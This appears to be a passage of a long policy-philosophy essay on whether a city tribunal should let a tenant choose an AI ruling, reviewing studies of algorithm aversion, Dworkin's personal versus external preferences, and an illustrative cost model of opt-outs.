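Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of −0.21 small. If people rate decisions on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, it means that AI decisions score about 0.3 points lower on average than human ones, for example 4.2 instead of 4.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who rated the AI would have given a lower rating than a random person who rated the human about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no aversion.

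This result could come from slight reluctance in nearly everyone, or from two large groups whose opposite views almost cancel out. It therefore does not mean that 21 per cent of people reject AI, and the city can't use it to estimate how many tenants would ask for an AI ruling.

Zehnle and colleagues also found that responses varied widely around the average. People reacted worst to AI with a body, such as a robot, and better to AI assistants or plain algorithms. They reacted worse in transport and public safety than in business and management. Responses also became less negative over time, especially when people judged the AI's competence, and in the most recent years the aversion was close to zero. The aversion was also weaker in more realistic experiments.

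This trend is encouraging for the tenant's side, but experimenters may have changed what they test over the years, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people now view the same machines more favorably. Most of these people were also reacting as consumers. A tribunal that can order someone to pay may have more in common with public safety, where reactions were worse, than with office software.

The other meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), covers which tasks people would rather leave to AI. It uses experiments that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in the same context. Coders rated how capable people think AI is in each context, compared with humans, and how much the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans *and* the task did not need personal treatment, according to *Why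 people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an account from MIT Sloan, a co-author's business school.

Forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting both meet the two conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer does not, because patients want a doctor to treat them as individuals even where AI does the job equally well. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal treatment, but it fails the other condition because people doubt that AI can do it.

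In one version of the analysis, Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the median rating on each question. A positive *d* here means people preferred AI.

| AI's capability, as people see it | Need for personal treatment | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −0.59 to −0.22 |
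| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −0.99 to −0.41 |

Another version of the analysis left out eight outliers and grouped the tasks somewhat differently. Its four averages were 0.27, −0.43, −0.36 and −0.47. People again preferred AI only in the first group, but the last group no longer stood out so clearly. Individual experiments also varied widely. For the tasks in the top row, Qin and colleagues expect 80 per cent of new experiments to find a *d* between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find aversion to AI even for these tasks.

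They also tested a simpler idea, that people want machines for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones. Thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts for how much logic and how much emotion they involved. Neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI. Whether a task seemed to need personal treatment was a better predictor.

It isn't obvious whether a deposit dispute needs personal treatment. Adding up rent arrears needs little, but a tenant who scrubbed the carpet for two days probably wants someone to consider her case individually. The people running a system may also disagree with the people it judges about how personal a task is. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who regards sorting CVs as impersonal work, while the applicants consider their applications very personal. City officials who process 10,000 disputes a year could easily make the same mistake as the recruiter.

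MIT Sloan says the meta-analysis covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. The four groups in the table add up to only about 38,000 people, so the larger figure may count some of them more than once. The age of the research matters more, because the articles that Qin and colleagues included date from 2000 to 2022. Most participants had therefore never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. If people now think AI is more capable, some tasks may have moved up the table since. That change in opinion would not be enough to move tasks that people think need personal treatment, because participants preferred humans for those even when they rated AI's ability highly.

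### People choosing who will judge them

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 Americans a question closer to the tenant's. Each respondent imagined one of four decisions: whether a coffee shop would give them a gift card, whether a bank would lend them money, whether they would join a clinical trial of a promising treatment, or whether they would have to pay a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to decide. It then described each decider's cost, speed, accuracy and information, and let the respondent switch.

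Bambauer and Risch give the main results in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*:

| Situation | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Price equal | 43% |
| Algorithm offers a better price | 61% |
| Speed equal | 48% |
| Algorithm faster | 57% |
| Price and speed both equal | 38% |
| Price equal, algorithm faster | 47% |
| Speed equal, algorithm offers a better price | 57% |

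Overall, 52.2 per cent chose the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch present this as evidence that fear of algorithms is exaggerated, but the figure depends on what the survey offered. It is almost exactly halfway between 43 and 61 per cent, and between 48 and 57, as one would expect if the algorithm had an advantage for about half the respondents and a disadvantage for hardly any. The figure would presumably have been lower if the human had been cheaper or faster as often as the algorithm was.

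When respondents did not know either decider's error rate and everything else was equal, 65 per cent chose the human over the algorithm. When both had low error rates, 60 per cent still did, so doubts about the algorithm's accuracy can't fully explain the preference.

The preference was not very firm, though. When one decider made many errors and the other few, 74 per cent chose the more accurate one. Only 26 per cent chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy at the same price, but 42 per cent did when the algorithm's price was better. Access to private information made no meaningful difference.

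Bambauer and Risch say that people wanted humans more as the stakes rose, but the bank loan result does not fit that pattern. The algorithm was chosen by 58.4 per cent of people for the loan and 56.4 per cent for the coffee gift card, although a car loan usually matters more. In the traffic case, 56 per cent chose a human, which may be because the decision was about whether someone had broken the law. If so, the traffic case is the closest of the three to a tenancy dispute, and its result is less favourable to the tenant than the overall average.

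People also tended to stay with the decision-maker they were first assigned, perhaps out of habit or laziness. In the survey, 62 per cent of those first assigned to an algorithm stayed with it, and 58 per cent of those first assigned to a human stayed with the human. A city that gives everyone a human adjudicator unless they ask for AI would therefore probably receive fewer requests for AI than one that makes each party choose.

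Bambauer and Risch were presenting this research as early as 2017. They left out grave decisions such as criminal sentences, and their respondents had nothing at stake because the fines and loans were hypothetical.

Chugunova and Luhan ran an online experiment with real money, in which pairs of people earned tokens by tossing a coin, counting zeros on a screen and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The three tasks stood for luck, effort and talent, because people disagree about which of these deserves a reward. A third party would then redistribute the tokens between the two, and each person said whether that party should be a human or an algorithm. If they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

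The human was a stranger with nothing at stake, told only to "make a fair decision". To build the algorithm, Chugunova and Luhan asked 506 people in Britain and Germany how they would divide the tokens. When one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, for example, about 76 per cent of respondents left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with that probability.

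People chose the algorithm over a human about 63 per cent of the time, though Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to prefer a human unless they feared bias. To test whether fear of bias mattered, they had everyone first choose between two paintings. In one version of the experiment, the human decider and both members of the pair knew which painting each had chosen, so the decider could favour someone with similar taste. People chose the algorithm 63.89 per cent of the time in this version and 63.25 per cent in the version without that information. Whether someone stood to gain or lose from the decider's taste also made no difference.

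The experiment shows that people may want an algorithm without fearing bias. It doesn't rule out an effect of fear of racial bias, because a shared taste in paintings is a very weak basis for prejudice and the human deciders showed no sign of acting on it. The result can therefore be reconciled with the hospital experiments of Bigman and colleagues, in which reading about racial inequality pushed people towards an algorithm.

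Another explanation is that participants were choosing many people's judgment over one person's. The algorithm drew on the opinions of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger who might have odd ideas about fairness. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that this risk explains the result, because people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But a general question about risk can't completely rule out this explanation. The tenant might have a similar reason for her choice if the city trained its AI on thousands of past rulings, since she would be exchanging one adjudicator's view for something closer to the view of all of them.

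Self-interest also had some influence. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human, but those who had been luckier with the coin were not.

Surprisingly, participants later rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on a seven-point scale, for both fairness and satisfaction, even after Chugunova and Luhan had accounted for who gained and who lost. People reacted much more strongly to decisions that followed no consistent principle, which lowered fairness ratings by 1.38 points. The algorithm made such decisions 13 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for humans, because it settled each type of token separately. A better algorithm might avoid that problem, but participants still rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher when the two were equally consistent.

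Getting the kind of decider they had asked for did not make people any happier with the result. Participants who had no choice of decider were about as satisfied as those who had one. This experiment therefore gives the city little support for claiming that an AI option would make tenants more content, so the city would need another reason to value the choice.

Almost all the participants were students from a pool in Hamburg, and they earned less than €9 on average. Chugunova and Luhan (2022) circulated the results as a working paper that March, before ChatGPT existed. Their algorithm was much simpler than a current AI system and could not take account of what people said or explain its decisions. That makes its popularity more striking, but the lower ratings may not apply to a system that can do both.

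### People choosing for everyone else

Most residents who would vote on the tribunal's rules have no dispute before it, so they would be observers of decisions about others. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed about 9,000 Americans in that position, asking them to compare pairs of hypothetical decision-makers for either pretrial release or bank loans.

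The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of the options and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. In the bail version, every decider came with a crime rate, meaning the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and two false positive rates, showing how many white and how many minority defendants it had wrongly kept in jail. Some respondents always compared a human with an algorithm. The figures for the two came from the same ranges, so neither was better on average.

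Respondents in this group preferred the human to the algorithm by 7.6 percentage points for bail, about 54 per cent to 46, and by 4.3 points for loans. To be equally popular, a bail algorithm needed a crime rate 8 points lower than an otherwise identical human judge's. Treating white and minority defendants more equally could not close the gap if everything else stayed the same.

These averages hide large disagreements. In the bail version, about a third of respondents believed that, in the real world, algorithms were both fairer and better at preventing crime, and they chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. About 40 per cent believed the same of humans, and they chose the human 63 per cent of the time. Democrats preferred the human by 4.5 points and Republicans by 12.7. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how well humans and algorithms make decisions, even though respondents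 saw figures. Perhaps they didn't believe the figures or thought them incomplete.

People weighed performance in much the same way whichever decision-maker they were judging. The crime rate mattered most to them, and the gap between the two false positive rates mattered least. Closing a 20-point gap mattered only as much to them as lowering both rates by three points. Yet 26 per cent had said their top priority was fairness, compared with 20 per cent who chose avoiding wrongful detention. The table did not show the gap, so some respondents may not have worked it out. But respondents who took longer over the survey, and those with college degrees, gave it no more weight than others did.

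In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after an opposition campaign of roughly $10 million portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. Because the alternative was cash bail and not simply a human judge, the vote doesn't prove that people care more about fairness than the experiment suggests. But it does show that the arguments voters hear about an algorithm may have little to do with the trade-offs they would make if they saw the numbers.

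Bansak and Paulson (2023) reported the main results in *Public Opinion on Fairness and Efficiency for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* a year before the published article appeared in December 2024. Their survey presented the "algorithm" only as a label with some figures. Respondents may have imagined a credit score, whereas someone answering today might imagine a chatbot that asks questions.

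### Job seekers in 2026

In a more recent choice experiment, Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 American job seekers, who might face such decisions themselves. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems, picking the one they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in who made the decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent). They also differed in whether applicants received an explanation, could ask for a human from the start, or could have a human review a rejection, and in whether someone independent had checked the system for bias.

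Having a human make the final decision mattered more than any of the other procedural features. Compared with AI deciding alone, it raised the probability that an applicant chose the system by about 27 percentage points. The other features had smaller effects:

- a human review after rejection: 15.6 points
- the option of asking for a human from the start: 12.9 points
- an explanation: 12.8 points
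- an independent check for bias: 6.8 points

Reducing wrongful rejections of qualified people from 30 to 10 per cent was worth 28.5 points to applicants. They valued having a human decide roughly as much, which is a strong preference.

The value of an appeal hardly changed when the system's error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and the same was true of asking for a human. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points either way as negligible, and both results fell well within that range. If applicants had wanted human review because it would catch the system's mistakes, it should have been worth more to them when the system made more mistakes.

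People may therefore value being able to reach a human partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. Applicants might have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer mistakes than stated.

In the experiment, applicants preferred a hybrid procedure to AI alone. This offers only limited support for purely human judgment, because every system they could choose involved AI, which either decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human.

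It also doesn't show how many applicants wanted AI to decide alone. The figures combine what people prefer with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority who always reject AI could outweigh a majority who lean slightly towards it. The choices were hypothetical, and applicants could not reject both systems. They also gave up nothing to get the features, whereas a real appeal takes time, which the tenant wants to save.

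Wang and colleagues also asked whether respondents considered AI hiring legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that used it. On a five-point scale, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and willingness to apply 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. If many of a city's tenants started using an AI tribunal, some might similarly disapprove of it but use it because they need their money.

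### Whether a human reviewer closes the gap

If people mostly want a human to have the final say, the city could let an AI system draft the ruling and an adjudicator approve it. Several experiments test whether people consider this procedure fair. They start from the "fairness gap", the difference between people's fairness ratings of human and AI judges.

Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, looked for ways to offset the fairness gap between human and AI judges without restoring a human judge. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, reports what appear to be their figures. Human judges scored 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly below 4, but an AI judge that offered a hearing and gave interpretable decisions scored as well as a human judge who did neither. People may therefore want a human judge partly for the chance to speak and to get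 an answer they can understand. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, tested how different ways of giving reasons affected perceived fairness, using 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the hybrid solution. In two experiments with a total of 7,651 observations or participants, people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm or a hybrid of the two. According to an NJB notice of the same title for a talk on the research, the experimenters also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or only briefly.

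Overall, the hybrid procedure eliminated the gap, even when the human review was minimal. People seemed to care much more about whether a human made the final decision than about what that person did beforehand. The procedure closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The abstract does not explain this difference. A city that relied on the average result could overlook the residents least reassured by human sign-off.

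Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. Their 264 participants rated AI decisions as less fair than human ones, but hybrid decisions as about as fair as human ones. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between hybrid and human judges, so the larger experiments are stronger evidence.

These results are fairness ratings, and Chugunova and Luhan's participants showed that people can choose one decider and rate the other more highly. A city might still find the hybrid appealing, because a brief review would delay the tenant's ruling only slightly and most residents might think it as fair as one from an adjudicator working alone.

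Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human reviewer can make a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate. Residents who judged the tribunal by how fair it seemed might not notice the flaws.

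## Which preferences should count against a collective right

If people judge a tribunal partly by appearances, the city can't take either side's preference at face value. The residents may want human adjudicators because they misunderstand what an AI system can do, and the tenant may want an AI ruling for the same reason.

### Mistakes on both sides

The forecasters in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) often rejected an algorithm even after watching it outperform a person. A forecaster who does this makes their own forecasts worse. But if residents vote to keep AI out of the tribunal because of one notorious ruling, their mistake also harms the tenant.

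The tenant might be making the opposite mistake by trusting the AI while knowing almost nothing about how it works. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) points out that overestimating or underestimating algorithms can be harmful, sometimes to third parties.

Whether a preference is a mistake depends partly on who decides better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) say that avoiding an algorithm that generally outperforms people looks like a serious mistake, although someone may still have a good reason to want a human in a particular case. Avoiding the algorithm is sensible if people do better, and may or may not be a mistake if nobody knows which does better. Sunstein and Gaffe say much the same about algorithm appreciation.

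Nobody seems to know the answer for tenancy disputes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes the study of decision aids in law as "still in its infancy". It reports that the first field experiment on risk assessment tools, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. That experiment tested advice to judges, so it provides little evidence about a system that rules alone. For now, neither the tenant who trusts the AI nor the residents who distrust it can show that the other side is irrational.

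Even if AI decisions were clearly better on average, that would not settle every case. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail in which an algorithm outperformed 90 per cent of judges but did worse than the best 10 per cent. If tenancy disputes were similar, a tenant with a randomly assigned adjudicator would usually get a better decision from the AI, but a tenant who knew that she had one of the best adjudicators would not.

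A tenant who overrates the AI mainly hurts herself, and a clerk can correct her by explaining how it performs. If most residents underrate it, they hurt her, and she can correct their mistake only by winning a vote. This is a reason to examine the majority's beliefs more carefully than hers. But it is a weaker reason if thousands of tenants overrate the AI at once, because they might then leave everyone else without competent adjudicators and not get better rulings themselves.

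### What better information would change

Sunstein and Gaffe identify about a dozen sources of algorithm aversion. Some are mistakes that information should correct, while others are values that a resident could keep even after learning everything about the AI's performance.

The simplest reason people distrust an AI's decisions is that they don't know how it makes them. An algorithm can predict which jokes a person will find funny better than the person's friends can, because it compares that person with many others who have a similar sense of humour. Many people doubt this, but they trust the algorithm more once someone explains how it works. A resident who thinks the tribunal's AI picks rulings more or less at random might also trust it more after an explanation.

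But a little information can also mislead. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch report preliminary findings that people who knew nothing about either the human or the algorithm were about equally divided between them. A very brief description of the algorithm's data moved many of them towards the algorithm, and a very brief description of the human's experience moved fewer towards the human. The city could therefore influence a referendum by choosing which description to print on the ballot.

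People forgive human mistakes more readily than machine mistakes, and this preference is harder to classify. If a human and a machine make the same kinds of mistakes equally often, it makes little sense to abandon only the machine. However, a tired adjudicator's mistake may affect one tenant, while a software flaw may affect every tenant with a similar lease. A resident can reasonably worry about repeated errors, though for the same reason he should also worry about prejudices that adjudicators share.

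Some factual doubts have little to do with accuracy. Sunstein and Gaffe describe ride-hailing drivers who ignored an algorithm's advice about where to look for passengers. The company had designed the algorithm to make the best use of its drivers as a group, not to raise each driver's income, so some drivers may have been right to ignore it. Lowens, in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, similarly explains aversion as a mismatch between the algorithm and the task. Even if the tribunal's AI perfectly predicted how the human adjudicators would have ruled, that would not reassure a resident who thinks those adjudicators have always been too kind to landlords.

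The desire for agency fits the tribunal badly as a reason for wanting human judges. Sunstein and Gaffe describe people who would rather plan their own holiday than leave it to an algorithm, even if the algorithm would plan a better one. They note that this assumes a choice between deciding for oneself and relying on an algorithm, not between relying on another person and relying on an algorithm. Litigants don't decide their own cases, so a resident who goes before a human adjudicator has no more control over the ruling than the tenant would have with the AI. The residents may still value agency as a group, because human adjudicators let them settle the city's disputes among themselves. That value concerns how the city governs itself, not only what happens to the resident who holds it.

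Moral objections to algorithms may reflect people's values or their mistakes. Sunstein and Gaffe say that some people have thought their objection through, while others are following a rule of thumb or an emotional reaction. They suggest that good data might overcome some of these objections. They also warn that aversion to algorithms may be strongest in serious matters such as bail and medical treatment, where rejecting a more accurate algorithm would do the most harm.

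One way to find out what a resident objects to is to ask whether he would still object if the AI made half as many mistakes as the adjudicators. If he wouldn't, he was worried about mistakes, but if he would, his objection probably rests on a value, such as the belief that only a person should judge another person. *In Praise of Computation* reports that information made a significant number of people more favorable to algorithms but didn't change the views of a significant number of others. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment also placed about the same value on an appeal to a human whatever the system's error rate. Some people whose views don't change may just be stubborn, but the city shouldn't assume that more facts would persuade them.

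Other residents may object to how a machine treats people, which the city could address by changing the machine. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer. A resident who dislikes unexplained rulings may therefore accept an AI that gives reasons for its decisions.

The tenant's reasons should be examined in the same way. She wants her deposit this week. Evidence about accuracy might persuade her to wait, but it couldn't show that she is wrong to want the money this week. Her belief that the AI will ignore how she looks, however, is a factual claim that could be false.

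### Preferences about other people's cases

Even if the residents know the facts and still want human judges, some of their preferences may be the wrong kind to count against the tenant. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who wrote *Paternalism*) made an influential argument about this in "The DeFunis Case", a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books that was the basis of a chapter in his book *Taking Rights Seriously*.

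Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a city can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. The swimmers' preference for a pool is personal. People who never swim may have an external preference for the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. If the city counts these external preferences, they add to the swimmers' own. The theatregoers may then lose because their neighbours think less of them, even if more people would have used the theatre.

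Ronald Dworkin thought that counting people's preferences about what others should be allowed to have violated a right to "treatment as an equal", which requires a government to show the same concern and respect for everyone. His main example was Sweatt, a Black applicant whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in 1945 under a state law that admitted only white students. Segregation might have satisfied more preferences than it frustrated in Texas at the time. But many of those preferences were about what Black people should be allowed to have, so Dworkin argued that adding them up could not justify the law.

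The tribunal's case is much milder, but the distinction can change the count. Imagine that 1,000 residents vote on whether to require human hearings for everyone. The requirement wins by 700 votes to 300, and the voters have these main reasons:

| Vote | Main reason | Residents | Kind of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require human hearings | I want a human to decide my disputes | 400 | Personal |
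| Require human hearings | No machine should judge anyone | 200 | External |
| Require human hearings | I want competent adjudicators to exist in case I need them | 100 | Personal |
| Allow AI rulings | I want an AI ruling for myself | 120 | Personal |
| Allow AI rulings | Other people should be free to choose | 180 | External |

The 400 residents who want a human for themselves would still have one if the city exempted the tenant. Their preference supports keeping the tribunal but gives the city no reason to refuse her. The 200 who object to machines judging anyone have an external preference, and so do the 180 who support her on principle. That leaves 100 residents against the exemption and 120 for it. Real voters have mixed reasons, and some care more than others, so the city could not declare that the tenant had won on this count alone. But the majority of 700 to 300 is a much weaker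 reason to refuse her when we consider what each voter stands to lose.

The 200 might still be right that no machine should judge anyone. Ronald Dworkin, replying to readers in The New York Review of Books later that year, denied that external preferences are bad in themselves and observed that liberals must have some. He objected only to using their popularity as a justification. An official may argue directly that a policy is just, which Dworkin called an "ideal" argument, and others can dispute it. Wide agreement makes the policy easier to adopt but not more just. On this view, the moral objection to machine judges deserves an answer even if only one resident holds it, and it is no stronger when 200 do.

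Defenders of the collective right can reply that the residents have a personal interest in how the city decides the tenant's case, because the tribunal is a shared institution. This is clearly true of the 100 who may need competent adjudicators one day. Their wish doesn't depend on what they think of the tenant or her way of settling disputes.

It is less clear whether to count the preference of a resident who says he wants to live in a city where people judge one another. Ronald Dworkin warned that some personal preferences are "parasitic upon external preferences". For example, a white student's wish for white classmates is about whom he studies with, but it often comes from contempt for Black people. The resident's wish might similarly come from disapproval of people who would rather deal with a machine.

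Suppose 500 pairs of landlords and tenants a year began to settle their disputes privately. The adjudicators would lose as many cases as if those pairs had chosen AI rulings, and the shared practice would lose as many participants. A resident who would welcome the settlements but forbid the AI rulings can't be worried mainly about either loss. He may have another personal reason, such as not wanting the city to depend on a machine that somebody must check. If he has no such reason, his preference looks external.

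The reply therefore succeeds for some residents. Interests in having competent adjudicators and in not depending on an unchecked machine are personal. The wish for a shared practice can also be personal, like a party guest's wish for company. But another guest's wish to go home is personal too, and the first guest's wish doesn't automatically outweigh it.

Ballots don't record people's reasons, which makes the distinction hard to apply. DeBell, in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*, criticises the empirical side of Ronald Dworkin's argument and raises the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group. If a survey showed that most supporters of human judges had external reasons, we still wouldn't know why any particular resident voted as he did. There is also a democratic objection to ignoring votes because of the reasons behind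 them. *Worse Than Human?* argues that, for the sake of legitimacy, policymakers must consider people's views about algorithms even when they override those views.

These objections make the distinction a poor rule for counting votes, but it can still guide a council in justifying its decision. If the council refuses the tenant, it should be able to identify something residents would personally lose or defend the claim that machine rulings are unjust. Majority opposition alone is not enough. The tenant's right to treatment as an equal does not guarantee that she gets her way. Ronald Dworkin thought a government could respect this right and still leave someone worse off, provided it gave that loss its proper weight.

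### Choosing the AI and preferring the human

The tenant might choose an AI ruling and later wish she had gone to an adjudicator. Most participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment chose the algorithm, yet participants rated human decisions slightly higher. The city would offer the algorithm if it went by their choices, but it might keep the humans if it went by their later ratings.

The experiment's design explains part of the conflict. Chugunova and Luhan had participants choose a decider six times, with a new partner each time, and showed them no decisions until they had made all six choices. Participants also had only a general description of the algorithm, with no warning that it might treat the different kinds of earnings inconsistently. They therefore chose the decider they expected to be fair, and later rated the decisions they received. Some might have chosen differently if they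 had seen the first decision before choosing again.

The later ratings are more informed but not obviously a better guide. They depended largely on how much money people kept, and losing parties tend to be unhappy with any tribunal. A city that went only by satisfaction would have an incentive to please whichever side complained more. It would also override the tenant's choice based on a prediction of what would satisfy her, which is paternalistic even if the prediction is right.

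Choosing an AI may also change how people experience it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) indicates in its title that the benefit of an AI's support depends on whether people chose it. If rulings worked the same way, offering the AI to people who asked for it would be better than imposing it on everyone. But comforting someone is very different from ordering a landlord to pay, and Chugunova and Luhan found no such benefit from choosing.

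The city can use the ratings to inform the tenant's choice without overruling it. It could tell her that earlier tenants were a little less satisfied with the AI than with adjudicators, and explain why if it knows. If she still wants the AI because she needs the money this week, she has decided to risk the same dissatisfaction.

### Preferences that change with use

The number of people who want an AI ruling may also change once the city offers one. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human immediately afterwards. That effect might have been brief, so the researchers also ran a study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI daily for a month. The paper's overall conclusion is that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it.

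According to *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), people who use algorithms to make decisions also change with experience, but researchers still lack a unified method for measuring the effects of repeated exposure. Experience could also turn people against AI. A few badly mistaken rulings might put tenants off for years, as the behaviour of the forecasters studied by Dietvorst and his colleagues suggests.

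Still, an exemption that the council approved with a few unusual tenants in mind could soon cover most of the tribunal's work. Suppose 200 tenants ask for AI rulings in the first year and the number grows by half each year. Eight years later, more than 5,000 would ask, out of 10,000 disputes.

Both an exemption and a ban shape what residents want. Defenders of a binding right may discount the later preferences on the grounds that the exemption created this demand, but a ban keeps people unfamiliar with AI rulings and perhaps suspicious of them. Under either rule, we can't observe what residents would want without the city's influence, so it seems more useful to ask why they changed their minds. Tenants may have come to prefer the AI because they saw that it corrected its mistakes and treated them fairly, in which case their preference reflects something they learned. But if they preferred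 it because the city had closed half its hearing rooms and adjudicators now took a year, their preference would be a poor reason to close the remaining rooms.

If the collective right rests on its popularity, a change in preferences could undo it. If 700 votes out of 1,000 justify refusing the tenant today, 700 votes the other way would justify abolishing human judges later, even if some residents still wanted them. Raz's account partly avoids this problem because it counts interests, and people can have an interest in something they don't want. Even if all the residents came to like the AI, they might still be better off with a person who could notice its mistakes. But defenders of the right would then have to show that the residents had this interest, instead of pointing to how they voted.

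### What a well-informed preference would require

The tenant's preference for an AI ruling would be well informed only if she knew how often the AI and the adjudicators make mistakes in disputes like hers, and whether either does worse with people like her. She would also need to know what the AI's designers built it to do, what evidence it considers and whether a person could correct its ruling. She should hear what earlier tenants thought of their rulings. She should also understand what might happen to the adjudicators if many others made the same choice, since she might, like Anna, care more about keeping human judges than about a quick ruling.

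Her preference should also stay the same when both deciders are described fairly. If she wants the AI after reading about its training data but changes her mind after reading about an adjudicator's 20 years of experience, her preference isn't settled yet.

Hardly anyone who prefers a human could pass this test. Most residents don't know their adjudicators' error rates, and the city doesn't ask them to find out before a hearing. It would be unfair to require this knowledge only of people who want the AI. The standard works better as a list of what the city should tell both groups.

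Much of this information does not exist yet. The tenant can't produce it, but the city could run the AI on a few hundred closed disputes and ask experienced housing lawyers to compare its rulings with the original ones without knowing which were which. The lawyers would sometimes disagree about the right answer, but they could probably spot a missed clause or an ignored photograph. Until the city has tried something like this, it can't justify refusing the tenant on the ground that she doesn't know enough.

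## How individual opt-outs can weaken a shared capacity to judge

Whether the city may refuse the tenant depends partly on what would happen to the tribunal if many other residents also chose AI rulings. If they did, the tribunal could be damaged in four ways.

Adjudicators might get too little practice. Someone who hears 200 disputes a year learns what cleaning normally costs and can spot an inflated bill, while someone who hears 20 may not. The city could employ fewer adjudicators and give each of them enough work, but with too few it would have nobody to cover for illness, hear appeals or train newcomers.

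Human hearings might also become too expensive. The tribunal has to pay for its building, records and training whether it hears 10,000 disputes or 1,000. When some residents choose AI decisions instead, those who stay each have to pay more, which gives some of them a reason to switch too.

Fewer hearings would probably produce fewer public precedents, which also help people who never go to the tribunal. Suppose an adjudicator decides for the first time who pays when a tenant's electric bicycle catches fire and scorches the floor. Once she publishes her reasons, other landlords and tenants know roughly how a similar dispute would be decided, and many can settle without a hearing.

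The tribunal might also lose its most useful supporters. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways ran badly despite competition from lorries because the lorries took away the customers who would have complained most effectively. The railways' managers could then ignore the rest. In the city, a company that lets out hundreds of flats would notice a closed hearing room long before a tenant with one dispute did, and its lawyers would know which councillor to call. If the company moved to AI rulings, the council could cut the tribunal's budget with less opposition. Tenants who expect prejudice have less power, but they are the most likely to complain about it, so adjudicators might have less reason to improve once those tenants had gone.

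Hirschman's argument depends on who leaves, and the city can't be sure who that would be. Adjudicators and lawyers would keep lobbying for human hearings. A landlord company might want to keep the tribunal in case the AI started ruling against it. The city would therefore need to know who was asking for AI rulings, as well as how many people were.

### A tribunal with invented numbers

A simple model shows how rising costs could empty the tribunal. All its numbers are invented, so it illustrates how opt-outs might behave but can't be used to estimate how many a real city would have.

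Suppose the tribunal has fixed costs of $2 million a year, which is $200 per dispute if humans hear all 10,000. Each hearing costs another $300 for the adjudicator's time. If a share *x* of residents with disputes opt out, the rest must cover the fixed costs:

cost of a human hearing = 300 + 200/(1 − *x*)

An AI ruling costs $100, and residents pay the full cost of whichever they choose. Some care more than others about having a human. The amounts they would pay for a human hearing instead of an AI ruling are spread evenly from $0 to $*V*. A resident opts out if the human hearing is worth less to him than its extra cost, which is 200 + 200/(1 − *x*). Because the amounts are evenly spread, the share of residents who opt out equals the extra cost divided by *V*:

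*x* = (200 + 200/(1 − *x*)) / *V*

The share *x* appears on both sides because each person who leaves raises the price for those who stay. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, *Vx*² − (*V* + 200)*x* + 400 = 0, which can have two solutions.

If *V* is 1,500, the solutions are one third and 80 per cent. When everyone has a human hearing, the extra cost is $400 and about 27 per cent of residents would rather have the AI. Once they leave, the extra cost rises to $473 and about 32 per cent prefer the AI. Each round of departures is smaller than the last, and they stop once one third of residents have left, when a human hearing costs $600. This point is stable. If half the residents left, the extra cost would be $600, only 40 per cent would want to stay away, and the others would start coming back.

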